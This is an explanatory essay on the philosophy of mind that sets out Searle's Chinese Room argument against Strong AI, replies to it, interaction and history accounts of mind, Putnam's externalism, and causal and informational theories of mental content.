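# Accounts of mind that require the right program, the right contact with the world and the right history

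## What is Strong AI, and how does the Chinese Room argue against it?

Strong AI is the thesis that running the right computer program is enough to have a mind. The American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) coined the name, and attacked the thesis in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) with a thought experiment called the Chinese Room, in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following a program but understands no Chinese. Some philosophers defend Strong AI. Others agree with Searle that no program is enough on its own, and ask what else a mind needs. One proposal is that the system running the program must also be in the right causal contact with its surroundings. A stricter version also requires the system, or the states inside it, to have the right history, such as one of learning or natural selection.

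### Programs, symbols and aboutness

A program is a list of instructions that fixes, for each input and each internal state, what to do next. A person can carry them out. In 1948 the mathematician Alan Turing described a chess program for a "paper machine", a person who works out each move by following written English instructions. *The Chinese Room Argument*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that this person need not know how to play chess, or even that a string like "N–QB7" has anything to do with chess. Something runs a program (philosophers also say that it implements or instantiates the program) when its physical states change as the program prescribes. Several of Searle's critics add that, if the input had been different, the thing would have to have gone into the state the program prescribes for that input. One program can therefore run on very different materials.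 Searle cites the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who worked out how to build a computer from a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones.

The syntax of a set of symbols is their form and the rules for handling them. Their semantics is what they mean. A logician can specify which shapes count as symbols and which strings may follow which before saying what any of them mean. Computers work on the form. In Searle's example, someone types "2 plus 2 equals?" and the machine prints "4". It can do this by responding to the shapes alone, and in his view the numeral means nothing to the machine.

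Intentionality is the technical word for aboutness, and it has no special connection with intending to do something. The belief that it is raining is about the rain, while a vague anxiety with no object is a mental state without intentionality. Words on a page are about things only because we arrange it so. Block (1995) observes in *The mind as the software of the brain* that we could decide tomorrow that the name "McCarthy" will stand for Chomsky. Philosophers call this derived intentionality, because it comes from the people who use or interpret the words. A thought about Chomsky has original intentionality, because it is about him for the thinker without anyone having to decide that it is. Searle holds that the states of a computer have only the derived kind. The philosopher Daniel Dennett rejects the division, arguing that all intentionality is derived, in people as much as in machines,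 since talk of beliefs and desires is a tool for predicting behaviour.

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role, meaning what causes it and what it causes, and not by the material that plays the role. The standard comparison is with a doorstop, which can be a brick, a wedge or an old shoe as long as it holds the door. Similarly, an extraterrestrial with nothing like our neurons could be in pain. On the computational version of functionalism, the role that counts is a role in information processing. This leads almost directly to Strong AI, because two things that run the same program have the same information-processing roles in them, so if one has a mind, the other does.

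### The thesis and the room

Searle did not object to what he called weak AI, the use of computers as a tool for studying the mind. He objected to strong AI, which he described as the claim that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind". On this view, the computer literally understands things, and its program explains how people understand them. The claim is best read as saying that running the right program is sufficient for having a mind, however capable computers are or become. It can't plausibly mean that a computer and a mind are strictly identical, since, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, some computers weigh six pounds and no mind does.

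Searle took his example from the story-understanding programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues wrote at Yale in the 1970s. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying or tipping. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, people answer no, even though this isn't stated, because they know how restaurant visits usually go. If he is instead pleased with the hamburger and leaves a large tip, they answer yes. Schank's machines could give the same answers because his group had supplied them with a "script", a stored representation of what people know about restaurants. Schank wrote that one of these programs, SAM, understands stories in domains about which it has knowledge, but Searle is careful not to attribute the full philosophical thesis to him.

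Searle tests a theory of the mind by asking what it would be like if his own mind worked the way the theory describes, so he imagines doing the computer's job himself. He is locked in a room and knows no Chinese; the characters are meaningless squiggles to him. People outside hand him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with English rules for correlating it with the first. A third batch comes with more English rules, which tell him which shapes to give back in response to which shapes. He identifies every symbol by its shape alone. Unknown to him, the people outside call the three batches "a script", "a story" and "questions". They call the symbols he gives back "answers" and the English rules "the program".

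Suppose the story is the one about the burned hamburger, and the question is whether the man ate it. Searle compares shapes, follows the rules and passes out a string of characters that a Chinese reader takes to mean "No, he did not". He has practised so long, and the programmers have written such good rules, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. The same people also send him stories and questions in English, and they find his answers equally good in both languages. Much of the example's force comes from this comparison, because in English Searle knows that he is answering a question about a hamburger, while in Chinese he has no idea what he is answering, or that he is answering anything.

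Searle concludes that he has everything a program could give him and still understands nothing of the Chinese stories. A computer running the program has nothing that he lacks, so it understands nothing either. Critics had objected that understanding comes in degrees and kinds. Searle agrees, but replies that his argument needs only clear cases. He says that he understands German poorly, but that neither he nor the computer understands any Chinese.

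The argument also applies to programs more capable than Schank's, which could handle little beyond restaurants. In Block's version, the program describes the symbol processing in the head of an actual Chinese speaker. The man looks at a blackboard, which shows the number 17, takes book 17 from the shelf and finds the squiggles that have just come in. Following the book's instructions for those squiggles and the marks now on his scratch pad, he alters the marks, writes certain other squiggles on a slip for the people outside, and changes the number on the board to 193. A processor works the same way, with its current state, memory and input in place of the number on the board, the scratch pad and the incoming squiggles.

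### Two arguments

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy condenses the case against Strong AI into three lines:

1. If Strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese, C, such that anything running C thereby understands Chinese.
2. I could run C without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So Strong AI is false.

The reasoning is valid. Strong AI holds that anything that runs C understands, whatever it is made of, so a single thing that runs C without understanding would refute it. Searle can offer himself as that thing because functionalists insist that the material does not matter. Critics can still dispute whether the case is as he describes it. A few doubt that a man could run any program whatever. Others object that a human operator would take absurdly long over each reply, and Dennett thinks that a system too slow to cope with its surroundings is not intelligent. The philosopher Tim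 Maudlin disagrees, and he seems right about understanding, since someone who took a year over each sentence might still know what it meant.

Searle's wider argument, from 1984, has three premises: programs are purely formal, or syntactic; human minds have contents, or semantics; and syntax by itself neither constitutes semantic content nor suffices for it. He concludes that programs by themselves neither constitute minds nor suffice for them. The Chinese Room supports the third premise, since the man inside has all the rules for the Chinese symbols but doesn't know what any of them mean. If the argument is sound, it applies beyond language to any state with content, such as believing that it is raining or wanting lunch.

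Many critics reply that although a program by itself is only syntax, running it is a physical process with causes and effects. The philosopher David Chalmers parodies the argument: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. This is a fair criticism of the argument's wording, but Searle's 1980 paper contains an answer. Searle argues that whatever causal properties a machine has beyond those needed to run the program, the same program can run on another machine that lacks them, and according to Strong AI both would have minds. That leaves only the causal pattern common to every machine that runs the program. Chalmers thinks this pattern could be enough for a mind. Searle disagrees, and the argument from syntax does not show who is right.

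### The systems reply

The most common reply to the Chinese Room is the systems reply. Its defenders grant that the man understands no Chinese, but say he is only one component, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system of man, rules, scratch paper and stacks of symbols does understand. If the whole system, rather than the man, runs C, then Strong AI implies that the whole system understands, and the man's ignorance is no evidence against that. Block compares the fallacy of inferring that the system doesn't understand because the man doesn't to reasoning that Bill's company has never sold uranium to North Korea because Bill never has.

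Searle answers by supposing that the man memorises the rules and all the symbols and does every step in his head, so that he no longer needs the room. The man still understands no Chinese, and Searle reasons that the system cannot understand any either, because every part of it is now inside him. Searle adds that the only reason to credit the system with understanding is that it has the right inputs and outputs with a program in between. He argues that the same reason would apply to the stomach, since it also processes information at some level of description.

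The rejoinder is that what is false of the man need not be false of the system he now carries. Searle first reasoned from a part to the whole, and once the man has memorised the program he reasons from the whole to a part, which is also invalid. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in a 2002 paper summarised by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that modules in our brains solve the tensor equations that let us catch a cricket ball, though few of us could solve one if asked. Block describes the memoriser as an English-speaking system that implements a Chinese-speaking one, so that two intelligent systems share a body. To make them easier to tell apart, he turns the simulation into an office job. From nine to five the man does whatever the program dictates, and if somebody addresses him in English he asks them, in Chinese, to speak Chinese. If the Chinese speaker decides one afternoon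 to become a magician, it can't act on the plan after five until the man returns to work. The man is not aware of any of the Chinese speaker's thoughts, but it doesn't follow that there are none. Block notes that in real cases of multiple personality, one personality is often unaware of the others.

The philosopher David Cole comes to a similar view by imagining the conversation. Suppose the people outside ask, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The replies will not give Searle's height or describe his breakfast. If anyone understands those questions, it is someone with different memories and beliefs, and we can't learn anything about that person from Searle's failure to understand.

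This seems enough to show that the man's ignorance does not imply the system's, but it does not show that the system understands. Block himself says that we will see a second, Chinese-speaking system in the man only to the extent that we already find the symbol-processing theory of mind plausible as an empirical theory. The systems reply also leaves one of Searle's remarks unanswered. He says that the part of him that speaks English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese part knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". Considering the whole system instead of the man does not connect the Chinese symbol to hamburgers. Someone can therefore accept the logic of the systems reply and still think that something is missing. The robot reply tries to supply it by running the program in a machine that has cameras and limbs.

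### What Searle does not deny

In presenting the Chinese Room, Searle accepts that a machine could think. He considers this obvious, because "we are precisely such machines." He accepts that an artefact could think too, if its makers duplicated the relevant causes, for example with a nervous system sufficiently like ours. Even a digital computer could think, he says, in the undemanding sense in which anything that instantiates a program is a digital computer, because brains instantiate programs and brains think. He denies only that something could think solely in virtue of running the right program, and he compares such a program to a computer simulation of a fire, which does not burn the neighbourhood down.

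Searle's own account of what programs lack is biological. He holds that brains produce intentionality much as plants carry out photosynthesis, and that anything else with a mind must have causal powers equal to the brain's. He regards it as an empirical question whether Martians with a different chemistry could have such powers. Later he also tied understanding closely to consciousness. But the biological account rests on a separate premise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* sets out his 1990 version of the argument, which adds the axiom "Brains cause minds" after concluding that programs are not sufficient for minds. One can accept that conclusion and look for what is missing outside the skull, in a system's dealings with the things its symbols stand for or in the way it came to have those symbols. A computer might have such dealings or such a history.

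## What do the alternative accounts add to running the right program?

Two accounts turn such dealings and such a history into conditions for having a mind. They are easiest to compare with Strong AI when all three have the same form:

1. Strong AI: there is a program such that anything that runs it has a mind.
2. The interaction account: there is a program such that anything that runs it and interacts in the right way with its surroundings has a mind.
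3. The history account: there is a program such that anything that runs it, interacts in the right way with its surroundings and has the right past has a mind.

In *The Chinese room argument*, a handout for an MIT course, the philosopher Alex Byrne (2011) uses "strong strong AI" for the thesis that any possible computer running a certain program literally has cognitive states. His "weak strong AI" also requires the computer to be "embedded in the world in certain ways", for example by having certain causal connections between its internal states and states of its environment.

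An unsigned lecture, *The Chinese Room Argument and Replies to it*, sets out two alternatives to Strong AI. On the first, having a mind is running the right program on a physical system that can interact with the environment in the right sort of way. On the second, the system must also have the right history. The lecturer means a history of learning, perhaps including everything a human baby learns about using its senses and moving its limbs.

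Here, having a mind means having states with original intentionality, such as a belief about hamburgers. Feelings are a separate matter, and the lecturer notes that someone can think a machine could generate its own meanings without thinking it would have feelings, or even a perspective on the world.

### Enough for a mind, or needed for one

As worded in the list, the three positions concern only what is enough for a mind, and they don't conflict. If the program is enough by itself, then the program plus a camera is also enough, so strong strong AI implies weak strong AI. A conflict arises if interaction is also necessary for a mind, because a program can run on an isolated machine, and running it there would not be enough. The claim that a mind needs the right past conflicts with Strong AI in the same way.

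Someone can think a condition is necessary without thinking it is enough, even combined with the right program. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad thinks that symbols need to be connected to the world through something like a robot's senses and movements. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also thinks that a robot with such connections would still lack feeling, including the feeling of understanding. Conversely, someone could accept Byrne's weak strong AI and have no opinion about computers that lack the connections, because his formula covers only computers that have them.

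The lecturer's formula, "to have a mind is to run the right program" on a suitable system, is more ambitious. It reads like a definition, which would make every ingredient necessary, including the program, so people would have to be running programs too. Searle has a separate objection to this. He says the Chinese Room suggests, though it doesn't demonstrate, that programs have nothing to do with his understanding of English. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, one of the main architects of the computational theory of mind, replies that there is considerable evidence that mental processes involve manipulating symbols, and that Searle offers no other explanation of these processes. A defender of the interaction account can avoid this dispute by claiming only that the program and the right contact are together enough for a mind.

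These accounts still need to require the right program, because contact with the world is common. A thermostat, for example, responds to the temperature of a room. The computer scientist John McCarthy said that thermostats have beliefs, which Searle regarded as a disaster for any science of the mind because it would put minds everywhere. The interaction account gives no reason to agree with McCarthy, because a thermostat does not run the right program.

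### One program on three machines

Suppose a program, C, can hold a conversation in Chinese about anything and can also guide the actions of a machine that has cameras and limbs. Imagine three machines that run C.

One is a computer that has always drifted in deep space. Nothing from Earth has ever reached it, and whoever built it had never heard of Earth. Its input socket picks up only static, which by an enormous coincidence matches the signals that a camera and microphone would send from a snack bar in Beijing. The computer therefore goes through the same computational states as a robot standing in the snack bar, and outputs the Chinese characters for "one hamburger, please".

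Another case is a robot raised in Beijing. For several years it has watched people order hamburgers and carried hamburgers to their tables, and its teachers have corrected it when it brought the wrong thing.

The remaining machine came together by chance a second ago, a few steps from the robot. It is a duplicate, with each part in the same state as the robot's corresponding part. It has stored records of years in Beijing, though none of the recorded events happened to it. Its cameras work, and there is a hamburger in front of them.

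If the extra conditions are necessary as well as jointly sufficient, the verdicts are these:

| Machine running C | Strong AI | Interaction account | History account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer adrift in deep space | Mind | No mind | No mind |
| Robot raised in Beijing | Mind | Mind | Mind |
| Chance duplicate, one second old | Mind | Mind, if present contact is enough | No mind |

Without the claim of necessity, each "no mind" would become "no verdict".

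Byrne raises a doubt about strong strong AI by imagining a computer that has been floating in deep space forever, causally isolated from the city of Cambridge. He says that nothing could make a symbol in it refer to the city. This alone doesn't support the table's verdict of "no mind", because a computer that can't think about Cambridge might still think about numbers or its own workings. To reach that verdict, a defender of the interaction account has to argue that those thoughts also depend on contact, or that they wouldn't amount to a mind. But Byrne's point is enough to answer whether the computer understands Chinese, since it doesn't understand its word for hamburgers if the word doesn't refer to hamburgers.

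The verdict on the drifting computer also depends on what counts as interaction. The lecturer requires only that the system be "capable of interacting with the environment". A drifting computer fitted with cameras and arms could meet that requirement and still have no connection with hamburgers. Byrne's wording fits the motive for the account better because it requires the connections to actually exist.

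The lecturer also counts Alan Turing's view as a version of the interaction account, because a machine passes Turing's test only if it gives the right answers, at the right speed, in a typed conversation with a person. That is very limited contact, and the man in the Chinese Room already has all of it except the speed. The lecturer then describes a "Super Turing Test", in which people can also pass objects into the room and ask for anything from a painting to a scientific experiment. In the lecturer's version of the Chinese Room, the man relays orders in a Chinese takeaway without knowing they are orders, and he couldn't do the cooking. Contact with the food itself would be something Searle's man lacks.

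The duplicate has had such contact, if only for a second. Its cameras respond to the hamburger as the robot's do, and the same symbol becomes active inside it. If this is the right kind of connection, the duplicate meets the interaction account's condition. But some people would say that a symbol is connected with hamburgers only if earlier encounters with hamburgers produced it. If they are right, the duplicate fails, and the interaction condition already includes a history condition. The interaction and history accounts are separate only if interaction means what a system does, or would do, now.

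From this moment on, the duplicate could also learn as well as the robot can, but the history account requires a history of learning, not just the ability to learn. The duplicate therefore has to arise by chance. If engineers had copied the robot, the copy's states would come, through the copying, from the robot's years in Beijing, and it would be debatable whether the copy had the right past.

The three positions agree about the robot for different reasons. A defender of Strong AI can accept that raising a robot among people is the only practical way to get a program as good as C, but on this view any other way of getting the same program would have worked as well. On the history account, the upbringing is part of what makes the robot's symbols mean something.

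### The argument restated

The three-line argument against Strong AI relied on the premise that Searle could run C without coming to understand Chinese. Against the interaction account, that premise is too weak, because the account does not imply that everything running C understands. The argument has to become:

1. If the interaction account is true, there is a program for Chinese, C, and a way of interacting with the world, W, such that anything that runs C and interacts in way W thereby understands Chinese.
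2. I could run C and interact in way W without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So the interaction account is false.

For the history account, both premises must also include a past of the right kind, H. It would then have to be possible for Searle to run C, interact in way W and have a past of kind H without understanding.

These arguments are as valid as the original one, but the original story doesn't support the new second premise. The man in the room receives slips of paper, and only the people who write them connect the characters with hamburgers. So when Searle answers the robot reply, he changes the story by placing himself inside a robot. Some of the characters he receives come from a television camera, and some of those he gives out move the robot's arms and legs, but he knows neither fact. To extend the argument to the history account, he would also have to follow the rules inside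 the robot from its first day in Beijing through all its years of learning, and still know no Chinese at the end.

Even then, the "I" in the premise causes trouble. The argument works only if the one who fails to understand is also the one who meets the conditions, but the robot deals with hamburgers, while the man inside it deals with characters. Byrne therefore thinks that the Chinese Room has no force against either strong strong AI or weak strong AI. Searle is part of the computer's machinery, so his ignorance of Chinese is irrelevant to both. Byrne even thinks it misleading to call the systems reply a reply, since the claim that the whole system understands is the thesis Searle set out to refute. Byrne grants that there may be other reasons to doubt strong strong AI, such as the drifting computer.

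The interaction account implies that some way of interacting, W, is the right one, so a single arrangement that fails to produce understanding does not refute it. Fodor made this complaint in 1980. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accused Searle of inferring that no causal connection would do from the fact that a little man in the robot's head is not the right one. Searle's general reason for rejecting all such connections is that sensors of any kind can only supply the program with more symbols. This is true of the program, but the interaction account concerns the thing that runs the program, and that thing can have connections with hamburgers that are not in the rules it follows.

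### Is this still Strong AI?

Byrne's labels make the interaction account a kind of Strong AI, while the lecturer presents it as an alternative. If Strong AI is the thesis that the program alone is enough, the lecturer's classification is better, at least for those who think interaction is necessary. Searle's own definitions make this classification less certain. He began his 1980 paper with "the appropriately programmed computer", but later in it he wrote that, according to Strong AI, "instantiating a formal program with the right input and output" is sufficient for intentionality. He included inputs and outputs again ten years later. John McCarthy (1990), in *Notes for Chinese Room symposium*, quotes him as defining Strong AI by "the right sort of program with right inputs and outputs".

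Those inputs and outputs could be strings of symbols, or they could be dealings with objects, such as light arriving from a hamburger and a hand reaching for it. If they are dealings with objects, the interaction account is the same as Strong AI as Searle defines it. But Searle seems to mean strings of symbols, because he says that the man in the room has inputs and outputs indistinguishable from a native speaker's, and only writing goes in and out of the room. In that sense, even the drifting computer has the right inputs, because the static supplies them.

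This reading also makes sense of Searle's charge that the robot reply, by adding causal relations with the outside world, "tacitly concedes" that there is more to cognition than handling formal symbols. The charge is fair if Strong AI doesn't already include those relations, but not if it does.

Some of Searle's critics openly accept that running the right program is not enough. In his 1980 reply, Fodor agreed that running the same program as a brain is not, in itself, sufficient for having the beliefs that go with that brain. In *The Mechanical Mind*, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Tim Crane thinks that Searle begs the question by simply denying that thinking is formal symbol manipulation, but agrees with the denial. He says that neither Searle in the room nor the room alone can understand Chinese, but that meaning might begin to get a foothold if the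 outside world had some impact on the room. He adds that "this concedes that thinking cannot be simply symbol manipulation".

Computers could still think if this is right. A piece of paper with the right pattern printed on it is a banknote only if the right bank issued it, but printed paper can still be money, and the pattern still matters. Similarly, a computer is a physical object that runs programs, and it can have properties that its program does not give it, such as a camera, a place in Beijing or a past. Searle concludes in his 1990 *Scientific American* article that no digital computer understands Chinese "solely on that basis", meaning solely because it runs a program. Crane can agree and still expect that some computer will understand Chinese.

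In *Searle's Chinese Box* (1997), the philosopher Larry Hauser blames the confusion on the phrase "strong AI", which he thinks Searle uses for several claims at once. Hauser separates the claim that computers can think, or already do, from the claim that thinking is just running the right program. A person can reject the second claim and still accept the first.

Anyone who accepts the interaction account has to give up what Searle described as the basic idea of Strong AI, that the mind is to the brain as the program is to the hardware. On the interaction account, two machines could run the same program while only one of them had a mind, and reading the program would not be enough to tell which.

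Functionalism can accommodate the need for contact with the world more easily than Strong AI can. A functionalist can count the causes and effects that mental states have outside the head, and so can distinguish the robot from the drifting computer. A functionalist who counts only those inside the machine has to treat the two alike. The philosopher Georges Rey argued in 1986 that an isolated system like the one in the room is not functionally equivalent to a Chinese speaker who senses and acts in the world. The history account is harder to combine with functionalism, because the robot and its duplicate would now respond in the same way to anything that happened to them, yet on that account only one of them has a mind.

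### The brain's causal powers

Searle also holds that a mind needs more than a program, but he thinks the machine itself must have causal powers equal to the brain's. Suppose we replace the drifting computer with a living human brain that, by chance, goes through the same processes as the brain of someone eating in Beijing. Searle holds that certain brain processes are sufficient for intentionality, so the drifting brain should have thoughts, apparently including thoughts about hamburgers. On the interaction account, it has no thoughts about hamburgers because it has never interacted with them. The accounts also disagree about the robot in Beijing. For Searle, its interactions and history don't give it a mind unless its materials have the powers he attributes to the brain.

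On the interaction account, materials matter only for what they allow a machine to do. A computer made of toilet paper and stones could run C, but it would be far too slow to steer a robot across a street. The lecturer therefore agrees with Searle that a mind needs the right hardware, meaning hardware that is fast enough and can control a body. The lecture overstates Searle's view when it says that he thinks only an organic brain can think, since he left open whether a different chemistry could also produce thought.

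Searle requires anything with a mind to have causal powers equal to the brain's, but how much this rules out is less clear than it looks. Hauser finds two meanings in the requirement. If it means equal in the power to produce a mind, anything with a mind trivially meets it, and the robot in Beijing would too if the interaction account were correct. If it means equal in every respect, it does exclude the robot, but it doesn't follow from the premise that brains cause minds. Hauser compares this inference to arguing that dynamite can't kill anyone because atomic bombs cause death and dynamite lacks their powers. Searle's own comparison is with a diesel engine, which needs at least as much power as a petrol engine to drive the same car at the same speed. That would give the requirement a useful middle meaning, but engineers can measure an engine's power without first checking how fast the car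 goes, and nobody has a comparable way to measure the power to produce a mind.

The interaction and history accounts could become trivial in a similar way, because both rely on the word "right". If the right way of interacting is just whichever way produces understanding, nobody could disagree with the interaction account or learn anything from it. Searle made this objection to the many mansions reply, which suggests that engineers will one day build devices with whatever causal processes a mind requires, and that this will count as artificial intelligence. He didn't object to the prediction, but he pointed out that the reply replaces a precise thesis about programs with one that nobody could test. To avoid the same criticism, defenders of the two accounts have to specify what contact and history a mind needs without using words like "understanding" or "meaning".

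## Why would meaning depend on contact with the world, and on what kind of contact?

A defender of the interaction account has to show that meaning depends on contact with the world before specifying what kind of contact a mind needs. The best-known reasons for thinking it does come from the American philosopher Hilary Putnam (1926–2016), who described two cases in which thinkers are alike inside but mean different things by the same words.

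### Twin Earth

In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth. It is just like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is not H2O but a substance with a long chemical formula, which he shortened to XYZ. XYZ looks and tastes like water, quenches thirst and falls as rain, and the people of Twin Earth call it "water". Putnam set the example in 1750, when no chemist on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Oscar lives on Earth, and his counterpart on Twin Earth has a brain in the same states and has the same experiences. The argument is roughly this:

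1. Oscar and his counterpart are alike inside.
2. By "water", Oscar refers to H2O and his counterpart refers to XYZ.
3. If the inside of a speaker fixed what the speaker refers to, speakers who were alike inside would refer to the same things.
4. So the inside of a speaker does not fix what the speaker refers to.

The claim most open to dispute is that the two men refer to different liquids. Putnam argues that they do because people use "water" for whatever is the same stuff as the liquid around them, even if they don't know what that stuff is. If Oscar had visited Twin Earth and called a glass of XYZ "water", he would have been wrong, though nobody in 1750 could have corrected him. A critic can reply that in 1750 the word applied to any liquid that looked and behaved like water. But people have long accepted that a metal can pass every test they know for gold and still not be gold, and it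 would be odd if "water" worked differently.

The story has a small flaw, because human bodies are mostly water, so Oscar and his counterpart can't be exactly alike inside. Using robots instead avoids the problem. Suppose one robot runs the Chinese program C in Beijing and another runs it in Twin Earth's Beijing. Both go through the same computational states, but if Putnam is right, the same symbol refers to H2O in one robot and to XYZ in the other.

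A speaker's surroundings also include other people. Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" referred to elms because some people in his community could tell them apart. Tyler Burge extended the point from words to beliefs. In his 1979 example, a patient falsely believes he has arthritis in his thigh, when arthritis is a disease of the joints. If the people around him had used "arthritis" for a wider range of complaints, he would have had a different belief, which could have been true, even though nothing inside him was different. The view that such outside facts help to fix meaning is called externalism. Frances Egan (1991), in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic*, credits Putnam's and Burge's examples with making it the received view in semantics.

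### A brain in a vat

Oscar and his counterpart both have contact with a liquid. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam considered thinkers who have no normal contact with anything. A brain floats in a vat of nutrients, and a computer stimulates its nerve endings so that it has the experiences of someone living an ordinary life. A programmer who had seen trees might lend the brain's words a meaning, so Putnam supposed that there was no programmer. All thinking creatures have always been brains in vats, and the machinery that looks after them came about by chance. His argument about their words is simple:

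1. A thinker can refer to trees only if it has had some causal contact with trees, or with other things in terms of which it could describe them.
2. The brain in the vat has had no such contact.
3. So the brain's word "tree" does not refer to trees.

Putnam defended the requirement of contact by arguing that no picture or word refers to an object by its own nature. In one of his examples, an ant crawling across sand happens to trace a line that looks like Winston Churchill. The ant has not drawn Churchill, since it has never seen him and did not intend to depict anyone. Putnam thought that mental images and words passing through the mind likewise do not represent anything by themselves. He also imagined two machines that can hold a typed conversation but have no sense organs. If they were connected to each other, they could keep exchanging sentences containing the word "apple" even if the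 rest of the world disappeared, and he saw no reason to think that they were referring to apples.

Putnam also used the argument against a traditional form of scepticism. If the brain's word "vat" doesn't refer to vats, nobody can truthfully say "I am a brain in a vat". The interaction account relies only on the claim about trees, so it doesn't depend on whether this reply to the sceptic succeeds.

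### From content to having a mind

Putnam's arguments concern what thoughts are about. They don't show that a thinker without contact with the world would have no thoughts. Oscar's counterpart has a mind, and Putnam thought it absurd to deny that the brains in vats were conscious and intelligent, because they function by the same rules as our brains. He suggested that their word "tree" might refer to their tree-like images, or to the electrical impulses that produce them. A defender of Strong AI can therefore accept both arguments, and hold that the program gives every machine that runs it a mind while the machine's surroundings determine what that mind thinks about.

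The claim that everything running C understands Chinese is harder to defend. If the robot on Twin Earth uses the character for water to refer to XYZ, the language it understands is not quite Chinese. A defender could say that everything running C understands either Chinese or a language with the same structure, but that claim is weaker than the one Searle attacked.

Putnam's arguments don't show on their own that the drifting computer has no mind. That conclusion needs two more premises. The first is that every thought gets its content from contact with the world, directly or through other thoughts. The second is that nothing has a mind unless it has thoughts with content. The second is true by definition if having a mind means having original intentionality. But Block holds that there can be intelligence without intentionality, so even a computer that couldn't think about anything might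 count as intelligent.

The premise about thoughts is hard to apply to arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* asks how a mental plus sign could have a causal connection with addition, an abstract object. Philosophers who explain meaning by causes usually reply that their conditions are sufficient for meaning but not necessary. A mental plus sign might instead get its meaning from its role in calculation. But the drifting computer can calculate, so on this view it could think about addition without ever having had contact with the world.

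A defender of the interaction account could borrow Searle's premise that rules for handling symbols never give them any meaning. A computer with only such rules, and no contact with the world, would then have nothing that could give meaning to its plus sign or any other symbol. Twin Earth doesn't support a premise this strong. It shows that what is inside a thinker doesn't fully determine the content of their thoughts, but what is inside could still determine much of it. The case for contact is therefore strong for thoughts about water and hamburgers, but much weaker for the claim that an isolated machine could have no thoughts at all.

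### Meaning as causation

If thoughts about hamburgers need contact with hamburgers, the contact must be of the right kind, since hamburgers affect many things that don't represent them. The modern discussion began with the philosopher Dennis Stampe, who asked in 1977 what makes a photograph a photograph of Judy when she has an identical twin, Trudy. It is of Judy because she was in front of the camera and so played a part in producing it. Resemblance can't explain this, because the photograph resembles both twins.

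In *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, Fodor (1984) gives related reasons for explaining representation by causes rather than resemblance. Resemblance runs both ways but representation doesn't, since a sitter resembles a portrait without representing it. Two tigers may also look alike, but only one of them left a given set of tracks. Fodor adds that any theory of this kind should have the form "R represents S if C", where the condition C contains no words for meaning or thought. The interaction account has to meet the same standard to avoid becoming trivial.

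The simplest candidate is what Fodor later called the crude causal theory. Robert Cummins (1989) reports in *Covariance II* that, on this theory, each token (single occurrence) of a symbol denotes whatever caused it. The symbol type expresses the property whose instances reliably cause its tokens. On this theory, the mental symbol HORSE, written in capitals by convention, means horse because horses reliably cause HORSE tokens.

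But a cow on a dark night can also cause a HORSE token, and so can a drug, an electrode in the brain, or the question "Which animal do jockeys ride?" Suppose that of every 100 HORSE tokens in someone's head, horses cause 95 and cows on dark nights cause 5. We want to say that the person is wrong those five times, but the crude theory gives us no reason to, because the symbol could instead mean "horse or cow on a dark night", which would make the person right all 100 times. We can reinterpret any mistake this way, so the theory implies that nobody is ever mistaken. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because the unwanted meaning is a disjunction, a phrase of the form "this or that".

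Smoke means fire only if there is a fire, so this kind of meaning leaves no room for error. But a person can believe that there is a horse in the field when there isn't. A theory that can't allow for false beliefs explains only the kind of meaning that smoke has.

### Dretske's information theory

Fred Dretske, also at Wisconsin, proposed a more exact theory in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). Leaving out what the receiver already knows, a signal r carries the information that s is F only if the probability that s is F, given r, is 1:

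P(s is F | r) = 1

A mental state usually carries several pieces of information at once. If it carries the information that something is a horse, it also carries the information that the thing is an animal. Dretske therefore takes the state's content to be the most specific information it carries.

In the example above, and assuming that HORSE tokens have no other causes, the probabilities are these:

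P(horse | HORSE) = 95/100 = 0.95

P(horse or cow on a dark night | HORSE) = 100/100 = 1

So HORSE carries the information that there is either a horse or a cow on a dark night, not that there is a horse. Cummins points out that the formula rules out error, since a state can have a content only if that content is certain to be true whenever the state occurs.

Lowering the required probability to 0.95 would let HORSE carry the information about horses. Dretske's reason for not lowering it was that information should survive copying. If a message is right 95 per cent of the time about a second message, and the second is right 95 per cent of the time about a horse, the chance that both are right may be only 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. The chain could then fall below the threshold even though each link meets it. No threshold would deal with error in general either, because a nervous animal's symbol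 for a predator might be wrong nineteen times out of twenty and still mean predator.

Dretske instead tried to allow for error by separating a learning period from what comes after. During learning, a teacher shows the pupil horses close up and in good light, so that horses cause every token of the symbol HORSE. The symbol acquires the meaning "horse" and keeps it after the lessons end. If a cow on a dark night later causes a HORSE token, the token is false.

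Fodor calls this move "ingenious but hopeless". He doubts that there is any moment when a person stops learning a symbol and starts using it in earnest. The move also works only for symbols that people learn, which would mean that an innate representation could never be false. His main objection is that the lessons don't fix the right meaning. If a cow had wandered past on a dark night during the learning period, it would have caused a HORSE token, just as it does now. Once we count what would have happened, the lessons connected HORSE with "horse or cow on a dark night".

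Dretske can't easily ignore what would have happened, because he relies on it elsewhere. Fodor cites Dretske's view of someone who lives where there is both H2O and XYZ but learns the word "water" only from samples of XYZ. Dretske holds that when this person believes something is water, they believe it is either H2O or XYZ, because H2O would have had the same effect as XYZ.

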